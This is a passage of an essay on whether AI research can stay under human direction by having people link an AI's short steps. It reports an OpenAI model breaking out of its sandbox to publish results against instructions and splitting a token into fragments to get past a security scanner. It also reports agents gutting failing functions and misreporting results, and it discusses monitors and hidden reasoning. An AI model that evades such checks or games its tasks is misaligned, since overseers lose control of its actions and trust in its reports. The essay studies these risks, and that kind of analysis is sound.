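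Carlini wrote the goal and specified a few design details, such as the intermediate form into which the compiler should translate code before optimising it. No agent coordinated the others. Each session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent read progress notes left by its predecessors. It usually chose whatever seemed the most obvious next problem and claimed it by saving a text file, so that no other agent would start the same one. It then did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and released the task.

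The average session lasted at most roughly 2.7 hours, assuming all sixteen agents worked without a break, and cost about $10. Sessions were much longer than turns in Ought's relay but similar in structure, since every newcomer had to rely on notes. Carlini told the agents to keep these notes up to date, much as the relay players had learned to do.

He spent most of his own effort on checking. He collected test suites for compilers, and when new features began to break old ones, he added automatic tests that stopped agents from merging code that did this. He wrote that the checker has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different test. But compiling Linux was one enormous test, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote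 one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established C compiler. His new test compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel failed to run, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug. As with Apollo's three modules, someone had to find a way to divide the work before several workers could share it.

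The compiler passed 99% of most test suites but still had serious faults. Even its optimised output ran more slowly than GCC's unoptimised output. It had to call GCC for one small part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents' own version came out too large. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The result depended on the ability of each agent as well as on how Carlini split the work.

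Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner thought that AI was automating the implementation of software, which makes the design and long-term care of a program more important.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Bun's team had kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks of a kind that Rust largely prevents. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate its 535,496 lines. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so both this account and the compiler's come from inside the company whose model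 did the work.

Sumner chose the strategy himself. He had translated a similar program by hand when he first wrote Bun, and that experience led him to replace everything at once rather than piece by piece. He also decided that the new code should copy the old line by line, leaving improvements for later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. In other sessions, Claude listed how long every piece of memory should stay in use. Sumner read both documents, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

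One session translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. Each reviewer saw only the changes, not the first session's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because he thought the session that wrote the code would be biased towards accepting it. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code that compiled without errors would release the same memory twice.

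According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating all the files took about two days. Sumner ran 64 agents at once. If they worked in groups of four, as they did in the next stage, each group took about half an hour per file, so sessions were probably shorter than in the compiler project.

None of the new code worked at first. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, and Sumner's workflow sorted them by part of the program and handed them out. After that, the tasks came from failures in Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

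Sumner spent much of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions. The agents at first used commands that undid one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when told to make every part compile, some agents emptied the functions that had errors, and others added long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Sumner did not have to foresee these problems, because he could see them in the results and change the process, which is roughly what advocates of short-horizon AI expect of an overseer.

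Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code in July and found evidence that it used the Rust version.

### Where the direction came from

In both projects, people had settled what to build before the agents started. Textbooks have explained how to write a C compiler for decades, and the old version of Bun specified almost every detail of the new one. Carlini could test files one group at a time only because GCC already did what the new compiler was supposed to do. A laboratory building the first machine of its kind has no finished one to compare it with. The relay players also had a checker, but only for the final answer. They had to work out how to reach it themselves, and they solved one problem in ten.

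These projects are also imperfect tests of short-horizon AI, because Carlini and Sumner shortened the sessions but not the training horizon. A model trained only on single steps, as in MONA, might be worse at a two-hour session, and neither project shows how much worse.

Meyerson and colleagues hope to extend their method to finding a strategy, by having agents vote on each decision about how to split a task. They had promising early results with multiplying large numbers, but there are well-known ways to split a multiplication. Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. When it is not, voting makes the right answer less likely to be chosen. Suppose nine in ten proposals use the usual approach to a problem and one in ten uses a better one. Choosing a proposal at random would find the better approach 10% of the time, while requiring a lead of three votes would find it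 about 0.1% of the time (1/(1 + 9³)). Similarly, adding members with the same opinions to NASA's committee of June 1961 would not have led it to choose lunar-orbit rendezvous.

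## How far AI research depends on people for its strategy

Carlini and Sumner specified a result in advance and tested for it, which researchers often cannot do. In 2026 the leading AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and outside researchers gave agents whole research questions to answer alone. People still supplied most of the direction in this work, though it is harder to establish why.

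### The end of METR's scale

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that this is about as far as METR can measure without new tasks. Globaia, which charts METR's figures, gives roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and notes that METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable.

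METR also chooses each task and decides in advance what counts as success. If a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, an overseer could give it two working days of well-specified software work as a single step, with a 50% chance of success. METR does not measure whether the model could have chosen a task worth doing.

### What the companies count

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every day they worked. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

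The agents often needed help even after a person had chosen the task. OpenAI reports that over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure does not separate changes of direction from small corrections, so it gives only a rough idea of how much strategy people supplied. It also covers only tasks whose outcome an AI classifier could determine. A week spent finding out whether an idea is worth pursuing often has no clear outcome, so the figure probably omits much of the work where direction matters most.

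OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This is consistent with people setting the direction, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, since abandoning a project may take one sentence and running an experiment may take thousands of lines of code.

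Anthropic reported in the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the term. Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Only an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic rated none of its work at AL5.

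An AI can therefore lead a piece of research in this sense without having chosen it. At AL4 the person who writes the prompt still sets the course, though readers could take "drives" in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* to mean that Claude does. The rise from 1% to 26% means that one prompt now starts much more work than it did in February.

Anthropic compiled the index from workplace messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that AI may end up rating AI's work. Directing agents also seems to be becoming a bigger part of the job. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of employees' interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according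 to Anthropic figures reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

All these figures come from companies that benefit from their systems looking capable, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Anthropic let METR see results for unreleased models and interview staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research and did not think growth in computing power explained it.

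Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. METR did see signs that autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

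This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up research considerably while people keep control of the strategy. It only partly supports the advocates of short-horizon AI, because developers did not train these assistants on single steps. A doubling at one company is also much less than several decades of progress in one decade.

The estimate is uncertain. METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the gain, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR says that, as a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

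Staff give higher estimates. In a summary of Anthropic's June essay, gentic.news reports a March poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview. In informal polls in October, some employees estimated speed-ups of up to twelve times. These numbers can differ from METR's without contradicting it, since a person can write code twelve times as fast without the models improving twelve times as fast. But such polls are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed the research claims in an Anthropic risk report from February and warned that people find it difficult to give calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

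### Two questions for agents working alone

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do when nobody links their steps. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The researchers who had written the papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

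The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. They handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents, but the agents solved the other technical problems themselves. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

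The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the results disappointed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, each hasty rejection left them with a weaker idea.

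This habit can lead an agent to abandon methods that work. Suppose a method succeeds in 60% of cases where chance would give 50%. An agent that tries it on ten examples and gives up unless at least eight succeed will wrongly abandon it about 83% of the time. If its three best ideas are all this good, it will still abandon all three 58% of the time (0.83³). Testing on several hundred examples would avoid most of these mistakes, and the agents could have afforded it, since both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

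The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, over as many as fifteen rounds, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. In response, they narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither started again with a different approach. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. A person supervising the project might have needed only to read the reviews and say which objection was fatal.

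METR's curve suggests another explanation, which is that the task was simply too long. Suppose the original study took 500 hours and the agent's horizon was 17. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks five times shorter than its horizon, as models roughly did in Kwa and colleagues' data, then β is about 0.86, and the curve gives

σ(0.86 × (log 17 − log 500)) ≈ 5%

That extrapolates far beyond the shorter software tasks the curve was fitted to, but it shows that two failures in two attempts are unsurprising even if the agents have no special weakness in strategy. The agents' logs are evidence that length is not the whole explanation. If errors had merely accumulated, the work should have gone wrong gradually, but the agents made their worst decisions early, about how much a small test could prove and what to try next. However, agents work faster than people, so they may do weeks of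 human work in a few hours.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. Like the earlier agents, it failed to run large enough experiments or make a new contribution. It made the opposite mistake with its resources, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find and use real data, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial data.

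Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The project also required a paper, so an agent that found nothing could not just say so. Newer models may do better. According to R&D World, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks for agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. But a benchmark can only include tasks that someone knows how to score, and the agents in the project were already good at such tasks.

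The experiment also does not test the short-horizon proposal, since the agents linked their own steps. A follow-up could give two agents the same question and have a person choose among the second agent's proposals every few hours. If that agent produced a publishable paper, the cause of the original failures would be much clearer, and the number of decisions the person had to make would indicate how much strategy the work needed.

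### The next step and the whole plan

Anthropic has compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is close to what an overseer wants from short-horizon AI, a better next step than she would have thought of herself.

But a win rate does not measure how much each choice matters. Suppose that in 64 cases out of 100 the model's step saves a day, and in the other 36 it leads into a dead end that wastes five days. Someone who always followed the model would gain 64 days and lose 180. The model would help her only if she could recognise the dead ends. Anthropic says people are still better at recognising dead ends and choosing which problems matter, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weak at both.

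Anthropic's essay also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged those sessions. In their own experiment, the agents' AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected without hesitation.

*Planning is unsolved*, an essay by Elicit, which makes AI tools for research, distinguishes planning within a task from helping a person plan. Models increasingly plan well enough to get a program's tests to pass, but they are much less helpful to someone designing a drug's clinical trials or choosing fifteen drug programmes from eighty candidates. Elicit thinks a model seldom develops its own coherent picture of the situation, even when it raises good objections. It also expects slower progress on helping people plan, because a bad plan may take years to fail, while a wrong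 change to a program fails its tests at once.

This is one company's impression, and the company sells products meant to fill the gap, but its suggestions are still relevant to an overseer. Elicit recommends judging a plan largely by how the model arrived at it, for instance whether it took the relevant evidence into account and identified what was uncertain. This extends Ought's process supervision from single steps to strategy. In one prototype, a language model generates many ways a trial might unfold, varying the rates of enrolment and dropout and competitors' results. Another model then looks for conditions under which the plan would fail. With a tool like this, a person could look further ahead without any AI pursuing the plan as its own goal.

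### Looking ahead and acting on it

A model that works for many hours may still choose each action by how good it looks at that moment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. To find where a company's founder was born, for example, the agent should go from the company to its founder and then to the birthplace. But the company may also link directly to the country where it has its headquarters, and that link looks attractive because the question asks for a place.

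Wang and colleagues set traps of this kind for an agent that took the best-looking link at each step. It fell into one at the first step 55.6% of the time, and after its first error it recovered in only 5.4% of cases. When the agent kept several of the best-looking paths open, it fell into traps more often, 71.9% of the time. The researchers' method, FLARE, has the agent simulate paths three steps long, take only the first step of the best one and plan again. It reduced the trap rate to 17.8% and raised the recovery rate to 29.7%.

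They also prove that an agent guided only by scores for single steps can do arbitrarily badly, and that considering more options at each step does not fix this. Neither this proof nor Hassoon and Dredze's similar result rules out success when a far-sighted overseer sets the scores. Otani and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from planning one step at a time, probably because few of their questions had high-scoring steps that led to bad results.

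FLARE depends on being able to try out moves freely, which is easy in a network of facts and usually impossible with chemical experiments. The models in these tests were also well behind the newest ones. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, while an agent without it that was trained by reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time. Training may therefore give a model much of the foresight that FLARE adds.

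Models can also write out a plan and then not use it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. They examined 9,696 chains of reasoning from the 14 models that reveal their reasoning in full. They used another model, GPT-5, to turn each chain into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned.

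Suppose a player is choosing between moves A and B. She rates her position right after A at 0.6 and right after B at 0.4. But her reasoning also includes a reply to A that would leave her at 0.1, while the best reply to B would leave her at 0.3. A player who uses her whole search tree chooses B, and one who looks only at the position right after her own move chooses A. Chen and colleagues fitted both rules to the models' choices, and the short-sighted rule predicted them better for every model they analysed. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the short-sighted rule on 1,236 turns and the whole-tree rule on 512.

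The models looked fewer than two moves ahead on average, compared with four to six for people in earlier research. Skilled human players win mainly by searching deeper, but the more successful models won by considering more first moves. Chen and colleagues also deleted selected paragraphs from the models' reasoning, and the results again suggested that their choice of move depended mostly on the shallow parts.

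GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the tournament, but the analysis left them out because they show only summaries of their reasoning. The result may not hold for them or for later models. Shallow planning is also not a fixed limit of language models. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports large gains at chess, Connect Four and Hex from adding search. In one version, the model guided a separate search program, and in another it learned to write out the tree of moves itself.

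An overseer who finds a long plan in a model's reasoning can't be sure that the model is acting on it. The absence of a written plan doesn't prove that the model's horizon is short either, because training on long tasks could give it habits that lead to distant results, like those of a rat that has learned a maze. Success at a two-day task doesn't show whether the model planned two days ahead, chose one good step after another, or did something else.

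### Problems that come with a score

AI has made the most progress on its own where someone could state the goal as a number. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system bases its next proposals on versions that scored well. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which had been the fewest known since 1969. People chose the problem and wrote the test. The model didn't need to plan beyond the score of its next proposal, though thousands of proposals added up to a long search.

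The system also keeps many versions instead of only the best one, so a change that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent would have undone at once may survive until another change makes it valuable.

The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (2026) applied a similar approach to AI safety. Its agents worked in parallel on better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents worked for a long time, and the project reported doing better than a limited comparison group of people. The agents' methods were scored by the strong model's performance. Before the agents started, the designers had made the strategic decision that this measure was a good stand-in for the real problem.

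| Work | Who chose the problem | How long the system worked | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agents | OpenAI's researchers | Tasks worth up to a few days of human time | Researchers |
| Claude at the "leads" level | Anthropic's staff | Most of one task from a single prompt | The supervising person |
| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | Authors of the original papers | Six days | The same authors |
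| AlphaEvolve | The people using it | Many short proposals | An automatic test |
| Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher | Its designers | A long run of parallel experiments | The strong model's performance |

People chose the problem in every row. The systems differ more in how quickly they could find out whether they were on the right track. AlphaEvolve got feedback after every proposal. The agents writing papers had only AI reviewers, whose advice they used badly, and got no reliable verdict until the six days were over.

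This suggests that an overseer could extend what AI can do by turning a strategic question into a task that can be scored. This would work for some enabling steps, such as making a detector ten times as sensitive. Other strategic decisions, such as whether anyone needs a better detector, can't easily be scored.

### The forecasts of 2021

In 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that AI might prove hard theorems by wide, shallow search. Early support came in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They did so within the contest's two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and scored enough for a gold medal. AlphaEvolve fits his description even more closely, since it searches widely through small changes.

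These results support his forecast of what AI would achieve more strongly than they support his explanation. A system that solves a new Olympiad problem may have combined familiar techniques or formed an idea that was new to it, and the graders would see the same proof either way. If the reasoning was deep, it came without the long-range goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expected to accompany it, at least as far as anyone can tell from the contest.

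Yudkowsky also doubted that scaled-up models would write sound scientific papers. The work of Kirgis and colleagues' agents partly supports his doubt. The agents reported disappointing results honestly and supplied code to reproduce them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The agents were much worse at reasoning from those results. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had concluded from a few failed attempts that nothing could work.

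AI-written papers have occasionally passed blind review. One of three manuscripts from the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. A paper by another system, Zochi, entered the main proceedings of a language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. But blind review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round would have rejected about half of the papers accepted in the first. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted twenty would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

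Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the models' success in mathematics doesn't show what scaling alone would have achieved. This training may also partly explain why the models are weak at research, where few decisions have checkable answers.

The companies' figures so far look much like the gradual change that Ngo expected, with agents doing more of the engineering while people choose the problems. But the change has been quick. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. An index whose highest rating is "leads" for nearly everything AI can do would also give little warning before AI began choosing the problems.

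## What human linking costs and what follows if an AI does it

Even if short steps can add up to transformative work, a laboratory has to choose to work that way, and its competitors may not. The human overseer slows the work, since an AI might finish an hour's worth of programming in a minute or two and then wait for her to read it.

### How much time the overseer takes

Suppose people have to do a share h of a project themselves, such as judging steps and choosing directions, and AI does the rest s times faster than people would. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

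1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people keep a fifth of the work and AI does the rest fifty times faster, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6. An infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 5, because the people's fifth would take as long as before. Cutting their share to a tenth, with the AI still fifty times faster, would raise it to about 8.5.

The lower bar for transformative work is several decades of progress in one decade, a speed-up of perhaps three to five times. If AI does its share of the work fifty times faster than people would, people could keep just under a third of the work and still triple the pace, or keep about 18% and reach five times. So human linking is compatible with the lower bar. But a rival that used the same AI and left people only 2% of the work would go about 25 times faster than it did without AI.

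The formula assumes that AI speeds up everything people don't do, but AI can't speed up a cell culture that needs a week to grow. In a laboratory that waits a week for each result, four hours of human deliberation between experiments adds only about 2% to the time. Human judgement adds proportionally the most time in software and mathematics, where AI is fastest and the work doesn't have to wait for physical processes like cell growth.

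The overseer can reduce her share by judging longer steps. Suppose a project would take a skilled person 1,000 hours, and AI does all of it in 20 hours while people only review the results. In the table, a step's length is the time a skilled person would need for it.

| Length of step | Number of steps | Review per step | People's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 hours | 5.4 |
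| 8 hours | 125 | 30 minutes | 63 hours | 12 |
| 40 hours | 25 | 75 minutes | 31 hours | 20 |

Part of the saving comes from the overseer reviewing the work less closely. She spends ten minutes on each hour's worth of work when steps are an hour long, but under four minutes when they are eight hours long and under two when they are forty. At ten minutes per hour of work, an eight-hour step would take eighty minutes to review and she would save nothing. Longer steps save time without weakening the review only when the finished piece is easier to judge than its parts, as it was for Sumner, who could check the new version of Bun with the old tests. A week of exploratory research usually has no such tests.

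Longer steps also lengthen the AI's horizon. An eight-hour step amounts to eight one-hour steps that the AI linked by itself. In practice, people and AI therefore nearly always share the linking, and a laboratory decides how long the AI's steps should be.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Programmers already review one another's work in steps. Colleagues read each proposed change, called a pull request, before anyone merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this routine at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

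The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly figure for early 2025. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

Human reviewers did not keep up with the growing number of changes. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that automated reviewers examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If that growth and the percentages cover the same period, the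 number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of the new.

The reviewers seem to have had a nearly fixed amount of careful attention to give. In the formula, h fell because people judged a smaller part of the work, not because they judged it more efficiently.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the changes people had been reading did not need to be read. But these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain, and they do not separate routine fixes from changes that set a program's direction. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new programs. The size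 of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The preferred estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46, well below the doubling in the raw data.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. The short-horizon proposal reserves these decisions for people. However, developers also tended to say that code authors discussed designs with them in advance less often than before. An overseer who isn't consulted in advance first sees the direction of the work when it is already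 finished.

Giving reviewers AI tools did not obviously solve the problem. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is a correlation between survey answers, and the people with the longest queues may have been the quickest to try the tools. Developers said it helped more when their organisation gave reviewers support and time, and when authors checked their work more before submitting it. The second remedy suits short-horizon AI, because a laboratory could require the AI to fix whatever an automated reviewer finds before the overseer sees the step. This would use computing power instead of her time.

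### The pull towards longer horizons

Some firms have removed the bottleneck by dropping human review. StrongDM, which has agents develop its software, instructs them that people must not review the code. By contrast, Debian, which produces a free operating system, requires human review of every change.

Carlsmith worries that laboratories will train long-horizon systems directly because the short-horizon arrangement cannot compete. He expects strong incentives to train AI for aims people want help with, such as making a company as profitable as possible within a year. Even safety training pushes toward longer horizons, because a laboratory wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb that will not go off for ten years, though it may train that refusal on single short conversations.

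OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows both the appeal of long-running systems and the trouble they bring. An internal OpenAI model designed to work by itself for very long periods disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Critics of short horizons could reasonably cite this original result, but it doesn't show that a mathematician linking an AI's shorter steps would have missed the answer.

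The model's persistence caused the trouble. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better schedule for slowing the learning towards the end. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and published the result. Earlier models gave up at that point and returned to the user, which took up someone's time but let a person decide what to do next.

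In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them while its program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions is no longer enough, because each action can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

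The episode shows that a laboratory can't make a long-horizon model safe merely by adding a checkpoint at every step. It doesn't refute the proposal that people judge short steps, because that proposal also requires the AI to gain nothing from later steps. MONA's training is meant to ensure this, whereas OpenAI had built this model for long tasks.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Although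 this is the company's account of its own model, it is good evidence about competition, because OpenAI responded to the failures by supervising long runs more closely rather than going back to shorter ones.

### When an AI chooses the next step

Another way to remove the overseer's delay is to have AI do her job. In the lidar project, a text file would replace her memory. It would hold the goal (a cheaper sensor within two years) and the results so far. One call to a model would read the file and propose steps. A second would score the steps by how much they are expected to help by the deadline, a third would carry out the best one, and a fourth would update the file.

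Each call ends within an hour, and no part has an aim that lasts beyond its own call. The scoring call looks two years ahead, but only to make its score accurate. Yet the whole arrangement works towards the same sensor for two years and changes its approach whenever a laser performs worse than hoped. By Soares's behaviourist definition, the arrangement wants a cheaper sensor, though none of its parts does.

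The file is enough to carry the plan from one call to the next. Yudkowsky pointed out this kind of weakness in a 2021 discussion with Ngo about limiting how much a system can attend to. He said such a limit fails if anything the system can still see leaks information about past events. Carlini's sixteen agents relied on this, since each new session learned what to do from notes left by earlier ones.

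In the online debate about Soares's claim, one participant compared such systems to a short-sighted employee with a far-sighted manager. The employee works on a long project without caring how it ends, and the manager can move him to another one tomorrow without a struggle. In the original proposal, the manager is a person. If the file and the scoring call replace that person, people no longer do the linking but can still rewrite the file.

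Yudkowsky doubts that this separation offers much protection, because he thinks a system that only plans is one line of code away from a dangerous agent. In the lidar project, for example, the version with a human overseer stops after each proposal and waits for her decision. Someone could replace the line that waits with one that has a model predict her decision. The models would stay the same, but the 1,000-hour project with one-hour steps would take 20 hours instead of 187. The company that He and colleagues studied did something similar late in the study, when it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

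After that change, no person reviews the steps the search finds before they are carried out. Suppose the team may cancel the project if the next result is bad. Then presenting that result in a flattering way would help to produce a cheaper sensor, and an accurate planner could find that step even if no part of the system cared whether the project survived.

Carlsmith replies that the wrong line of code can make many things dangerous. A system that somebody could make dangerous is different from one that raises all the familiar worries about an AI with its own long-term goals. This is a good answer if a laboratory is determined to keep its overseer, since a planner that cares only about the current step won't rewrite the program by itself. It is less reassuring if the laboratory is losing a race and could save 167 hours by removing her.

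The other reply is that the goal is now in a file that anyone with access can read and change, and no part of the system benefits from keeping the old one. The participant who made the comparison with an employee added that people write the program around the model and can read its intermediate reasoning, which leaves little room for hidden aims. OpenAI's incident gives this some support, because the model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was splitting the token to get past the scanner.

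An opponent in the same debate agreed that a system with readable thoughts would be fairly safe, but expected the thoughts to stop being readable, because a more capable or more heavily trained model might use euphemisms when it considered something its supervisors would not like. The defender accepted that his argument would fail if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of from imitating people and from the program around it. Developers have since relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning, so his reply is now weaker.

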